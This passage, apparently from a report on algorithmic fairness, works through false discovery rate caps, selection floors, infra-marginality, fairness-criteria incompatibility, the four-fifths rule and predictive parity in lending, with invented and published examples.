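A cap limits the average risk among the people selected, so some of them can be much riskier than the average. With evenly spread scores and a 20% cap, the cut-off is a score of 0.6, so the last person selected has a 40% chance of being a mistake. Half of those selected have a risk above 20%. The classifier can include them only because it also selects people with scores close to 1.

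A rule against selecting anyone whose own risk of being a false positive exceeds 20% would be much stricter. It would require a score of at least 0.8 and select only 20% of the group, with a false discovery rate of 10%.

The slope of the frontier at s is (1 − η(s) − FDR*(s)) / s, which is the gap between the last person's risk and the average risk among those selected, divided by the share selected. When scores are evenly spread, the slope is one half at every s, so selecting another percentage point of the group adds half a percentage point to the false discovery rate.

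A cap applies to the average across everyone selected, which matters for the argument that it sets a minimum standard of evidence. A benefits agency with a 20% cap may investigate a claimant who has a 40% chance of being honest. That claimant can fairly object that the evidence against her is weaker than the cap suggests.

Lenders call the relationship between acceptance and default a strategy curve. Open Risk Manual's *Credit Scorecard Strategy Curve* defines it as the expected default or loss rate at each cut-off score against the corresponding acceptance rate. *A Learning and Control Perspective for Microfinance* (2022) traces a similar curve by varying the loan subsidy in a lending algorithm from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and recording the final approval and default rates. Higher approval rates came with higher default risk.

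*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a report for the nonprofit research centre FinRegLab, gives points on such a curve for American consumer credit. Zhao and Cochran built models to predict serious default within 12 months on credit accounts opened in 2018 and 2019, then simulated lenders that approve everyone whose predicted risk of default is at most 3%, 5% or 7%. The table shows the results for a machine-learning model that uses only credit bureau data.

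| Highest predicted risk accepted | Share approved | Share of all defaulters approved | Default rate among those approved, as a multiple of the rate if everyone were approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 67.66% | 11.23% | 0.17 |
| 5% | 76.00% | 18.88% | 0.25 |
| 7% | 81.18% | 27.15% | 0.33 |

The last column follows from the formula FDR = FPR × (1 − π) / s. Dividing FPR, the share of defaulters approved, by s, the share of all applicants approved, gives the FDR as a multiple of 1 − π, the default rate if the lender approved everyone. Moving from the 3% cut-off to the 7% cut-off raises the approval rate by 13.5 percentage points and doubles the default rate among borrowers.

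The predicted risks also allow an estimate of the default rates themselves. People with a predicted risk between 3% and 5% make up 8.34% of the population and 7.65% of the defaulters, so they default at 0.92 times the overall rate. If the predictions are accurate, the overall rate must be between 3.3% and 5.5%. The same calculation for people with a predicted risk between 5% and 7% gives a range of 3.1% to 4.4%. Together, the two ranges put the overall rate between 3.3% and 4.4%. About 0.5% to 0.7% of borrowers would then default at a lender with a 3% cut-off, and about 1.1% to 1.5% at a lender with a 7% cut-off.

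The riskiest borrower a lender accepts may be four or five times as likely to default as its average borrower. Zhao and Cochran describe their cut-offs as loss rates that lenders want to maintain across a portfolio, but the simulation limits each borrower's risk. A lender that only had to keep its average default rate at or below 3% could approve more than 81% of this population, compared with 68% when the limit applies to each borrower.

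Everyone in the data had already received credit from some lender. The simulation weights them to resemble people who opened new accounts nationally, but it cannot represent applicants whom every lender refused. If those applicants are riskier, as lenders presumably believed, the curve for all applicants would be higher.

The same simulations show that better information lowers the false discovery rate at a given selection rate. At the 7% cut-off, a logistic regression using credit bureau data approved 81.0% of people and the machine-learning model approved 81.2%. But the machine-learning model approved 27% of the defaulters, compared with 32% for the regression, so the default rate among the people it approved was about 15% lower.

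Adding information to a calibrated score never reduces the share of people a lender can approve under a cap on the average, but it can under a limit on individual risk. When Zhao and Cochran replaced a traditional credit score with a machine-learning model that combined the score with bank account data, approvals at the 7% cut-off fell from 81.5% to 79.4%. The drop is larger in the example with evenly spread scores, where a rule that accepts anyone with a risk of up to 60% selects 60% of the group, but would select only the 50% with Y = 1 if outcomes were known in advance.

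### Why a cap needs a floor

Multiplying both sides of the cap by the share of people selected gives

P(Y = 0 and Ŷ = 1) ≤ α × P(Ŷ = 1).

With a calibrated score, this becomes

E[Ŷ(1 − η − α)] ≤ 0,

where E is the average over the group. Each person selected contributes 1 − η − α. The contribution is negative for someone with a score above 1 − α, which makes room for someone with a lower score. With evenly spread scores and a 20% cap, the people who score above 0.8 make exactly enough room for those who score between 0.6 and 0.8.

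A classifier that selects nobody still satisfies this form of the cap, because Ŷ is then zero for everyone. A bank that meets the cap will also meet it after rejecting half of its approved applicants by lottery, apart from chance variation.

Whether this is a practical danger depends on what the decision-maker gains from selecting people. In their experiments, Keswani and colleagues assign a profit of 200 to each correct selection and a loss of 500 to each false positive. With these payoffs, a loan is worth making if the chance of repayment is above 71%. If scores are evenly spread, a bank with no cap would lend to 29% of the group and have a false discovery rate of 14%, so their 15% cap would not affect it. A classifier trained only for accuracy would select the half of the group with scores above 0.5, and the same cap would reduce that share to 30%.

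A benefits agency may have no such reason to select people. If its only instruction is to keep the share of mistaken inquiries below 10%, it can comply by investigating no one.

Keswani and colleagues therefore pair the cap with a selection floor. They call a classifier (α, λ)-feasible if

P(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 1) ≤ α and P(Ŷ = 1) ≥ λ.

They require this floor of the classifier already in use before their learning algorithm takes over. The floor rules out empty selections and provides enough selections to estimate the false discovery rate reliably, which their proofs require. If a bank lends to 4,000 of 10,000 applicants and 10% default, the standard error of its measured default rate is about half a percentage point. If it lends to only ten, the standard error is more than nine points, so the measured rate gives little evidence of whether the bank is meeting a cap.

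The floor also affects the bank's income. Keswani and colleagues argue that a suitable cap keeps the return in each round of decisions above some positive amount. With their payoffs, a 15% cap ensures an average profit of at least 95 per loan, but a bank that makes no loans earns nothing. Adding a floor of λ on the share of applicants approved ensures an average profit of at least 95 × λ per applicant.

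Their definition allows λ to be zero, which removes the floor. They set λ to zero in their experiments, so the results do not show how a positive floor would affect selection. Like their cap, the floor applies to the whole population, so a bank could meet it without lending to anyone in a small group. When a cap applies to each group, preventing this requires a separate floor for each group.

Jiang and Dobriban face the same problem when they require groups to have similar precision. They separately require a nonzero selection rate, and in practice keep it above a small positive constant to make the calculation stable. A floor chosen to prevent division by zero may be far too low to give a group meaningful access to a benefit.

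### Testing a cap and a floor together

A cap α on the false discovery rate and a floor λ on the selection rate can contradict each other. The ceiling provides a test that needs only the base rate π. If λ(1 − α) is greater than π, no classifier can satisfy both the cap and the floor. For example, with a base rate of 50% and a cap of 20%, a floor of 65% is impossible because at least 52% of the group would have to be correctly selected, and only 50% are positive.

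Passing this test shows only that perfect foresight would be enough. The full test uses the score:

1. Rank the group from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Take the top share λ, choosing at random among people tied at the cut-off.
3. Average 1 − η over the people taken.

A rule based on that score can satisfy both the cap and the floor if and only if the average is at most α. Larger selections don't need to be checked, because the frontier never falls as the selection rate rises.

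When scores are evenly spread, a 20% cap on the false discovery rate and a 50% floor on the selection rate pass the quick test but fail the full one, because selecting the top half of the group gives a false discovery rate of 25%. Meeting both limits requires a true positive rate of at least λ(1 − α)/π, which is 80% here, but selecting the top half reaches only 75% of the people with Y = 1. The decision-maker can raise the cap to 25%, lower the floor to 40% or look for better information.

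The accuracy of the full test depends on how well the score is calibrated. If only 80% of people with a score of 0.9 repay, averaging 1 − η will make a cap look easier to meet than it is. Known outcomes for a random sample of the group would allow a more direct test, but lenders rarely approve applicants at random.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applicants at random, and 66% of them fell at least three months behind on their payments. If those are counted as bad loans, the base rate of good loans was 34%.

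The company's other records do not fit that base rate. They contain 39,579 accepted applications, 39% of which turned out bad, and 18,047 rejected ones. If these were all the applications from the population that the random sample came from, Monedo would have accepted 69% of applicants, and at least 42% of all applicants would have been good risks, more than the 34% that the base rate implies. The records may omit many rejected applications, which would fit the 20–40% acceptance rate that Kozodoi and colleagues report for the company, or the random sample may have come from a riskier pool.

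If the base rate of good loans was 34%, Monedo could not have met a 40% approval floor under a 10% cap, because at least 36% of all applicants would have to be good loans. Under a 20% cap, it could have met that floor only with a scorecard that identified at least 94% of the good loans.

Kozodoi and colleagues tested several scorecards on the random sample and averaged the share of bad loans over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%. The average was 24% for a scorecard trained only on accepted applicants and 22% for their best method, which also used data on rejected applicants. Under random approval, 66% of loans went bad. The share of bad loans normally rises with the acceptance rate, so at 40% it was probably higher than these averages. Monedo would probably have had to approve fewer than 40% of applicants to meet a 20% cap with either scorecard.

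## What one cap does to groups with different base rates

When two groups have different base rates, a bank that applies the same cap to both can usually lend to a smaller share of the group with the lower base rate. The gap in lending can be much wider than the gap in base rates, because how many lower-scoring applicants the bank can approve without exceeding the cap depends heavily on how many people in the group have very high scores.

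Group A is the group with evenly spread scores from the previous section. Half of its members would repay a loan, and lending to its top share s gives a false discovery rate of s/2. High scores are rarer in group B, where the score η has density 2(1 − η) and only a third of members would repay. The scores are calibrated in both groups.

The share of group B above a cut-off t is (1 − t)², and the average risk among those people is two-thirds of 1 − t. Group B's FDR frontier is therefore

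FDR*(s) = (2/3)√s.

A 20% cap lets the bank lend to 40% of group A, with a cut-off of 0.6. In group B, (2/3)√s reaches 0.2 when √s is 0.3, so the bank can lend to only 9% of the group, with a cut-off of 0.7. Members of A are more than four times as likely to get a loan as members of B, although their base rate is only 1.5 times as high.

With perfect foresight, the bank could lend to 62.5% of A and 41.7% of B, in the same ratio as the base rates. The rest of the gap comes from the shortage of very safe applicants in B, where only 1% of people score above 0.9, compared with 10% in A. Each loan to someone that safe lets the bank also lend to someone riskier and stay within the cap.

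A stricter cap widens the relative gap.

| Cap | Selected from A | Selected from B | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 2.3% | 11% |
| 20% | 40% | 9% | 23% |
| 30% | 60% | 20% | 34% |
| 40% | 80% | 36% | 45% |
| 50% | 100% | 56% | 56% |

Lowering the cap from 20% to 10% halves lending to group A but cuts lending to group B by three-quarters. A regulator who tightens a cap to protect borrowers may therefore keep most of one group from getting loans.

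The bank could choose its borrowers in other ways, and each has a price.

| Rule | Cut-offs (A, B) | Selected (A, B) | FDR (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend up to the 20% cap in each group | 0.60, 0.70 | 40%, 9% | 20%, 20% |
| Use a cut-off of 0.60 for everyone | 0.60, 0.60 | 40%, 16% | 20%, 26.7% |
| Use a cut-off of 0.70 for everyone | 0.70, 0.70 | 30%, 9% | 15%, 20% |
| Lend to 20% of each group | 0.80, 0.55 | 20%, 20% | 10%, 29.8% |
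| Raise B's rate to four-fifths of A's 40% | 0.60, 0.43 | 40%, 32% | 20%, 37.7% |
| Lower A's rate until B's 9% is four-fifths of it | 0.89, 0.70 | 11.25%, 9% | 5.6%, 20% |

Raising group B's selection rate to 32% nearly doubles the default rate among its accepted borrowers, and the last borrower the bank accepts from B has a 57% chance of defaulting. Lowering group A's selection rate keeps the bank within the cap but helps nobody in B. If each group has 3,000 applicants, the bank refuses about 640 more people in A who would have repaid.

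### Equal averages and unequal cut-offs

A bank that lends up to the cap approves an applicant with a score of 0.65 if she belongs to group A but rejects her if she belongs to group B, even though her chance of repaying is the same. About 7% of group B have scores between 0.6 and 0.7 and are rejected while group A applicants with the same scores get loans. A cut-off of 0.6 for everyone would remove this difference, but 26.7% of borrowers from group B would then default, which exceeds the cap.

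Economists call this problem infra-marginality. The marginal borrower is the last one the bank accepts, and infra-marginal borrowers are the safer ones above her. The false discovery rate is an average over all accepted borrowers, so it depends on both the cut-off and how far their scores lie above it. Two groups can therefore have the same false discovery rate even if the bank uses a different cut-off for each. They can also have different rates under a shared cut-off, and in this example any shared cut-off gives group B a rate one-third higher than group A's.

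The problem has a long history in research on discrimination. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), the economist Gary Becker described a prejudiced employer as one who gives up profit to avoid dealing with members of a group. His Nobel lecture, published in 1993, applied the idea to mortgages. A bank that discriminates against minority applicants lends only to the safest of them, so it should earn more on those loans. Comparing the results of decisions across groups became known as an outcome test. The result compared is usually the default rate for loans and the hit rate for police searches.

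Becker's reasoning concerns marginal borrowers, but a bank's records mostly show averages. If the bank used a single cut-off of 0.6, an investigator applying an outcome test using these averages would see a higher default rate in group B and conclude that the bank favoured B. If the bank instead lent up to the cap in both groups, the investigator would see equal default rates and find no discrimination, even though members of B had to meet a higher standard.

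Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, looked for this effect in police searches. They devised a "threshold test", which uses search rates and hit rates to estimate how much suspicion officers require before they search someone. If an analyst knew that the scores in group B had the density 2(1 − η), they could infer a cut-off of 0.6 from a search rate of 16%. In practice the distribution of risk is unknown, so they assumed a mathematical form for it and estimated its parameters from many police departments at once.

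The researchers applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. They found that officers generally searched Black and Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers, and that comparing hit rates alone could mislead. The finding depends partly on the assumed form of the risk distributions, which nobody can observe directly.

Defenders of outcome tests can reply that drivers respond to the police, as Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001) argued in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*. If one kind of driver is more likely to carry drugs, officers search that kind more often, which deters those drivers from carrying them. In equilibrium, every kind of driver that officers search is equally likely to carry drugs, so the average and marginal hit rates are the same. Searches on a Maryland highway found drugs on 34% of Black drivers and 32% of white drivers, and the economists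 saw no evidence of prejudice against Black drivers.

This reply holds only if drivers know what makes them look suspicious and adjust their behaviour. It does not apply to credit. In Zhao and Cochran's simulation, the people just beyond a lender's 3% limit on individual risk were more than five times as likely to default as its average borrower, so the average was a poor guide to risk at the margin.

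A more recent defence, Gaebler and Goel's *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2025), compares both how often officials select members of each group and how often those selections succeed. Gaebler and Goel prove that when both comparisons point to discrimination against the same group, the conclusion is correct, provided that the ratio of one group's risk density to the other's rises steadily with the score, as the ratio of A's to B's does.

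If the scores measured the chance of carrying contraband, police using a single cut-off would search group A more often and find contraband on a larger share of the people they searched. So if police searched a group more often but found contraband on a smaller share of those searched, they must have used a lower cut-off for that group. COMPAS flagged Black defendants more often than white defendants, and a slightly smaller share of those flags were wrong, as tends to happen with a single cut-off.

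A common cut-off does not prove fair treatment either. Suppose a bank collects no useful information about group B and gives everyone in the group a score of one-third. The scores are calibrated, but a cut-off of 0.6 excludes the whole group, including the third who would repay. An investigator who compared only the cut-offs would miss the bank's decision not to learn more about B.

Infra-marginality is a weaker objection to a cap than to predictive parity. A bank that wants equal cut-offs can meet the 20% cap by using 0.7 for everyone, which gives false discovery rates of 15% in group A and 20% in group B. This rule would violate predictive parity because the two rates differ. The equal cut-off disadvantages group A, where the bank refuses another 300 of 3,000 applicants, about 195 of whom would have repaid.

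Which group has reason to complain also depends on whether selection helps or harms people. A cut-off of 0.7 for B and 0.6 for A puts B at a disadvantage when a lender is deciding who gets a loan. When police are deciding whom to search, A has reason to complain, because police search its members on weaker evidence than they would need to search someone in B.

### Chouldechova's identity

Alexandra Chouldechova derived an identity showing that when groups with different base rates have the same nonzero false discovery rate, their false positive rates, false negative rates, or both must differ.

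The ratio of false positives to true positives in a group is FDR/(1 − FDR), since both are shares of the people selected. False positives are also a share FPR of the people with Y = 0, and true positives are a share TPR of the people with Y = 1, so the same ratio equals FPR(1 − π) divided by TPR × π. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

FPR = π/(1 − π) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR.

The counts below are for 3,000 applicants from each group when the bank lends up to the 20% cap.

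| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 960 | 216 |
| False positives | 240 | 54 |
| False negatives | 540 | 784 |
| True negatives | 1,260 | 1,946 |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 64% | 21.6% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 2.7% |
| False omission rate | 30% | 28.7% |

The identity gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.64, or 16%, for group A and 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.216, or 2.7%, for group B. Among people who would repay, a member of A is about three times as likely to get a loan as a member of B, and among people who would default, about six times as likely.

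If two groups have the same false discovery rate and the same true positive rate, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate, which is the arithmetic behind the COMPAS dispute. All three rates can match only when the base rates are equal, or in extreme cases such as a classifier that makes no false positives.

The identity allows two groups under the same cap to have equal true and false positive rates, provided their false discovery rates differ by the right amount. With base rates of one-half in A and one-third in B, FDR/(1 − FDR) has to be twice as large in B as in A. If B's false discovery rate is 20%, A's must be 11.1%, and both meet the cap.

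The bank could reach this point by giving group A the same true positive rate (21.6%) and false positive rate (2.7%) as group B. But a threshold rule on A's scores could approve 21.6% of A's good applicants and only 1.3% of its bad ones. To equalise the error rates, the bank would have to choose its borrowers in A less carefully than it could.

### Equal selection rates and equal false discovery rates

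Equal selection rates and equal false discovery rates can hold together even when base rates differ. Everyone with Y = 1 is either among the selected or among the rest, so

π = s(1 − FDR) + (1 − s) × FOR.

If two groups have the same selection rate s and the same false discovery rate, their false omission rates must differ by the gap in their base rates divided by 1 − s. Suppose a bank lends to 20% of each group, and 20% of the borrowers in each group default. Then 42.5% of the people it refuses in A would have repaid, compared with 21.7% in B. The difference is 20.8 percentage points, which is the base rate gap of one-sixth divided by 0.8.

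The arithmetic of the confusion matrix allows this result, but the bank cannot achieve it with the information it has about group B. The lowest false discovery rate it can achieve when lending to 20% of B is 29.8%. A threshold rule cannot equalise the two groups' false discovery rates at any other shared level of lending either, because s/2 would have to equal (2/3)√s. That requires √s to be 4/3, which would mean lending to 178% of each group.

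The bank could still equalise the selection rates at 29.8% by choosing borrowers less accurately in group A. It could refuse everyone in A who scores above 0.8 and lend to the people just below them, or hold a lottery among the top 60% of the group. Either policy would roughly triple the default rate in A without giving anyone in B a better chance of a loan.

Better information about B can remove the conflict. Suppose a new score puts 36% of B at 0.85 and the other 64% at about 0.04, which leaves the base rate at one-third. The bank can then lend to 30% of each group with a false discovery rate of 15% in both, choosing at random among the people in B who score 0.85. So whether threshold rules can satisfy both criteria depends on the scores as well as the base rates.

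### Which criteria can hold together

Defrance and De Bie (2023) worked out systematically which fairness criteria are compatible. They considered seven, each of which requires some quantity to be equal in two groups:

- the selection rate
- the true positive rate
- the false positive rate
- the false discovery rate
- the false omission rate
- overall accuracy
- the ratio of false negatives to false positives

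They count a combination as possible only if the entries of both confusion matrices can vary over a real range, for a real range of unequal base rates. This excludes combinations that only a perfect or trivial classifier could satisfy.

All 21 pairs of the seven criteria are possible. Equal selection rates and equal false discovery rates together require only that true positives make up the same share of each group, and that false positives do too. Defrance and De Bie also found 12 maximal combinations, meaning sets of criteria that can hold together but not with any other of the seven added. Seven of these contain two criteria and five contain three, so no four of the criteria can hold together.

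Their results describe which confusion matrices can exist, but do not show that a particular bank can produce them. For example, lending to 20% of group A and 20% of group B with a 20% false discovery rate passes their test, but is not achievable with the scores available.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) examines three criteria together: equal selection rates, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. A group's selection rate is π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, where π is its base rate. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by the difference in their base rates times (TPR − FPR). The selection rates can therefore be equal only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, in which case the classifier is no better than random selection.

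Bargh and colleagues give an invented example of a bank that preselects mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, 33% of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, 10% of whom would. The bank selects 30% of each group, with true and false positive rates of 30% in both, so it meets the requirements that all three rates be equal across groups. But 67% of the experienced workers it selects and 90% of the young ones would fail to repay on time, the same false discovery rates it would get by selecting everybody. A 50% cap on the false discovery rate would rule out the bank's policy for both groups.

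Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove a stronger incompatibility for scores. They consider three requirements:

- independence, under which the score has the same distribution in every group
- separation, under which it has the same distribution among people with the same outcome
- sufficiency, under which people with the same score are equally likely to have Y = 1 whatever their group

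When base rates differ, no score that is both informative and imperfect can satisfy any two of these.

This is consistent with the finding that every pair of criteria is possible, because independence and sufficiency are much stricter requirements. Independence requires equal selection rates at every cut-off, not only the one the bank uses. Sufficiency also covers the people the bank refuses, while predictive parity allows the false omission rate to differ between groups to account for their different base rates.

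The theorem that gives the paper its name concerns checklists of fairness criteria, each of which compares the average of some function of people's features in two groups. Matsui Smola and Smola treat the difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with very many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in which to measure it. If the data differ at all but every measurement on a finite list is zero, the arrow must point in a direction that is not on the list. Some other criterion is therefore violated, even if the groups' base rates are equal.

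How much this matters depends on whether every difference in the data is unfair. A bank's male and female applicants may differ in average age, and a criterion can detect that difference without it being an injustice. The theorem also concerns comparisons between groups, whereas a cap limits each group's false discovery rate separately and can hold however much the groups differ. Still, the theorem gives a reason to doubt claims that a classifier is fair because it has passed a list of tests.

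Most of these results take base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) instead lets people choose their behavior after considering how the classifier will treat them. For example, someone may comply with a regulation because the fine for a positive classification is large. The base rate then depends partly on the "stakes", the rewards or penalties that follow from each classification.

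In this method, the institution first adds some randomness to its decisions so that both groups have the same true and false positive rates. It then adjusts the stakes for each group until both comply at the same rate. This compliance rate is the base rate, so the false discovery rates also match, by Chouldechova's identity.

The drawback is that people who receive the same decision may face different consequences. An agency might have to fine members of one group more than members of another for the same classification. Penn and Patty show that equal stakes are also possible in a broad set of circumstances, but not in general. The method also works only if people can choose Y. Larger rewards for repayment will do little for a borrower who defaults because she has lost her job.

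The results so far concern exact equality. Experiments in a later section show that classifiers can come closer to meeting several criteria together when equality only has to be approximate.

### The four-fifths rule

American employment law has long used a test based on selection rates. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a hiring procedure as having an adverse impact if it selects one racial, ethnic or sex group at less than 80% of the rate of the group it selects most often. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.4 and the procedure fails.

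A panel of professionals in California proposed the figure in 1971. Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted it in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Courts have questioned the threshold as arbitrary since the 1980s, and the guidelines allow a smaller difference to count if it is statistically and practically significant.

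The rule acts as a relative selection floor. Unlike the floor λ, it sets no minimum for the highest group's rate, so an employer can comply by hiring more people from one group or fewer from another.

Suppose the scores for groups A and B now measure the chance that an applicant will do a job well. An employer who hires as many applicants from each group as the 20% cap allows selects 40% of A and 9% of B, a ratio of 0.225. Loosening the cap raises the ratio slowly. It reaches 0.8 when the cap is about 60%, and by then the employer can hire everyone in A.

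Different cut-offs would also create a legal problem if the groups were defined by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for such groups on employment tests. With a single cut-off, the employer in this example can satisfy the four-fifths rule only by setting it at 0.2 or lower. At 0.2, the employer would hire 80% of A and 64% of B, with false discovery rates of 40% and 53%.

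A better test could avoid this outcome. With the improved score for group B, a cut-off of 0.6 for everyone selects 40% of A and 36% of B. The ratio of these rates is 0.9, and the false discovery rates are 20% for A and 15% for B. The employer therefore meets both the four-fifths rule and the cap without treating equal scores differently.

A procedure that fails the four-fifths test can still be legal. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a worker first has to show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, meaning that it disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. The false discovery rate may be relevant to the employer's defence, since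 it is the share of people hired who turn out to be unsuitable.

The rule's legal position weakened sharply in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel published *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. The opinion argues that the guidelines hold employers liable for unequal results without regard to likely intent, and so pressure them to make decisions based on race.

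The opinion mainly targets the Uniform Guidelines' requirement that employers validate procedures that have an adverse impact, and it does not name the four-fifths rule. The Office of Legal Counsel considers that requirement far more demanding than Title VII. Under the Office's reading, tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related, and a worker who proposes an alternative must prove that it would work equally well, taking cost into account.

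The example of groups A and B gives some support to the worry about race-based decisions. An employer with only the original scores would have to hire many unsuitable people under a common cut-off, and might be tempted to adjust the results by group instead. But a disparity can also be a reason to look for a better test, as the improved score shows. If the better test cost no more, a worker could point to it as an alternative even under the Justice Department's stricter reading.

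Federal agencies have begun to withdraw the guidelines. The law firm NT Lakis reports that the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, removed references to them from its regulations, effective 31 July 2026. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, though these dates were not binding. On that timetable, the four-fifths rule remains in the EEOC's guidelines at the end of 2026, although the federal government no longer wants to enforce the kind of liability the rule helps to detect.

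The EEOC's rescission would leave Title VII intact and would not change how other agencies interpret the guidelines. The Justice Department's opinion also doesn't amend the statute, and it doesn't end claims by private plaintiffs or claims under state law (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). Some states and cities are moving in the opposite direction, for example by requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. An employer whose classifier selects 40% of one group and 9% of another may therefore still have to defend it in court.

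## Why demanding equal rates differs from setting a cap

A bank never gains by refusing an applicant and lending to a riskier one from the same group if it has to keep its false discovery rate under a cap. It sometimes does gain if it has to equalise false discovery rates across groups, because it may need to raise one group's rate to match another's. In some populations, the most profitable way to equalise the rates is to refuse the safest people in a group and lend to the riskiest.

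### Swapping one applicant for another

Suppose a bank lends to someone with a score of 0.55 and refuses someone from the same group with a score of 0.75. Swapping them leaves the number of loans unchanged, so the bank still meets any selection floor. If the bank lends to 100 people in the group and expects 20 to default, the swap lowers expected defaults to 19.8 and the false discovery rate from 20% to 19.8%. With the payoffs that Keswani and colleagues use, 200 for a repaid loan and −500 for a default, expected profit rises by 700 × 0.2, or 140.

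The same is true of any such pair. Let g be the gain from a correct selection, l the loss from a mistaken one, and n the number of people selected in the group. Replacing person i with person j, who has a higher score,

- lowers the group's false discovery rate by (ηⱼ − ηᵢ)/n
- raises the expected payoff by (g + l)(ηⱼ − ηᵢ).

The bank can keep swapping until everyone it selects in the group scores at least as high as everyone it refuses. It then has a threshold rule, with a lottery if several people tie at the cut-off. This rule still meets the cap and the floor, and it earns at least as much as whatever rule the bank started with. So if any rule can meet the constraints, some threshold rule is optimal, whatever the distribution of scores.

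In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) reach the same rule by treating selection as a knapsack problem, where the goal is to fill a limited space with the most valuable items.

The argument assumes that the payoff depends only on whether a selection is correct. A lender that charges risky borrowers more interest may earn more from someone with a score of 0.55 than from someone with a score of 0.75. Replacing the first borrower with the second would still lower the lender's false discovery rate but might also lower its profit, so the lender could prefer a rule that skips some safe applicants even under a cap.

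A cap also lets the bank set each group's cut-off separately, regardless of the other groups' sizes or scores. It uses the cut-off it would have chosen anyway unless that breaks the cap, in which case it raises the cut-off until the group's false discovery rate falls to α. If a floor requires more selections, the bank lowers the cut-off just enough to meet it.

### Where the argument fails

Under predictive parity, a swap in one group can break the constraint. If the false discovery rate is 20% in both groups and a swap lowers it to 19.8% in one, the rates are no longer equal. The bank can often restore equality by lending to a few more low-scoring people in that group until its rate returns to 20%. The bank then makes more loans at the same default rate, so it earns more than it did before the swap.

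The bank can raise a group's false discovery rate by lending to riskier applicants only while enough of them remain. In a group where 60% would repay, lending to everyone gives a false discovery rate of 40%. If the common rate has to be 44%, the bank can reach it only by refusing some of its safer applicants.

In their paper on enforcing group fairness, Baumann and colleagues worked out which applicants a profit-maximising bank would refuse. They first fix the precision that all groups must share, which also fixes the average profit per loan. If that profit is positive, the bank wants to make as many loans as possible in each group.

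If the common precision is above a group's base rate, the bank lends to the highest scorers first and works down until the average score falls to the required level. If the common precision is below the base rate, the bank has to lower the average by refusing people. Refusing the highest scorers lowers it fastest and so loses the fewest loans, which makes the best rule to lend to everyone *below* some score and refuse everyone above it. The bank then chooses the common precision that gives the most profit. The proof assumes large groups with scores spread over the whole range from 0 to 1.

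Baumann and colleagues say that a rule satisfies "within-group fairness" if, in each group, everyone it selects has a higher score than everyone it refuses. Threshold rules meet this standard, except when they use a lottery to choose among people with tied scores. Baumann and colleagues call selecting the people with the lowest scores an extreme form of within-group unfairness, because everyone selected is a worse prospect than everyone refused.

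### Three invented populations

Baumann and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a bank that earns 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default. Without a fairness constraint, the bank lends to everyone whose chance of repaying is above 0.30. In the first of three populations, the base rates are 58% in group 0 and 60% in group 1. In the other two, which differ only in the size of group 1, the base rates are 39% and 60%. The last column of the table adds the cut-offs the same bank would choose under a cap set at the common rate.

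| Population | Size (groups 0, 1) | FDR with a cut-off of 0.30 | Best rule with equal FDRs | Common FDR | Cut-offs under a cap at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000, 20,000 | 35%, 37% | above 0.27, above 0.33 | 36% | 0.30, 0.33 |
| 2 | 20,000, 20,000 | 49%, 37% | above 0.44, above 0.08 | 40% | 0.44, 0.30 |
| 3 | 20,000, 2,000 | 49%, 37% | above 0.37, *below* 0.84 | 44% | 0.37, 0.30 |

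In population 1 the groups are similar, and requiring equal rates moves each cut-off by only 0.03. In population 2 the bank holds group 0, the disadvantaged group, to a much higher standard and lends to almost everyone in group 1. The loans it adds in group 1, to people with scores between 0.08 and 0.30, lose money on average. The bank makes them only to raise group 1's default rate, so that it doesn't have to cut lending to group 0 even further.

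In population 3, group 0 has ten times as many members as group 1, so raising group 0's cut-off to 0.44 would cost the bank far more than any change it makes in group 1. The bank instead sets group 0's cut-off at 0.37, which gives a false discovery rate of 44%. To match that rate in group 1, it refuses everyone with a score above 0.84.

Given the score distributions, this is perverse because the bank turns away the safest 12% of group 1, about 90% of whom would repay, while lending to the 8% with scores below 0.30, about 22% of whom would repay.

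Under predictive parity, the lender refuses the best applicants in group 1 because this earns it about 31,500, compared with about 30,500 if it had to use a threshold rule in both groups. It would earn about 34,000 with no constraint and about 33,100 under a 44% cap. Under the cap it would treat group 0 exactly as it does under parity but leave group 1's cut-off at 0.30, so every good applicant it refuses in group 1 under parity would get a loan.

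### Detaining more people to equalise precision

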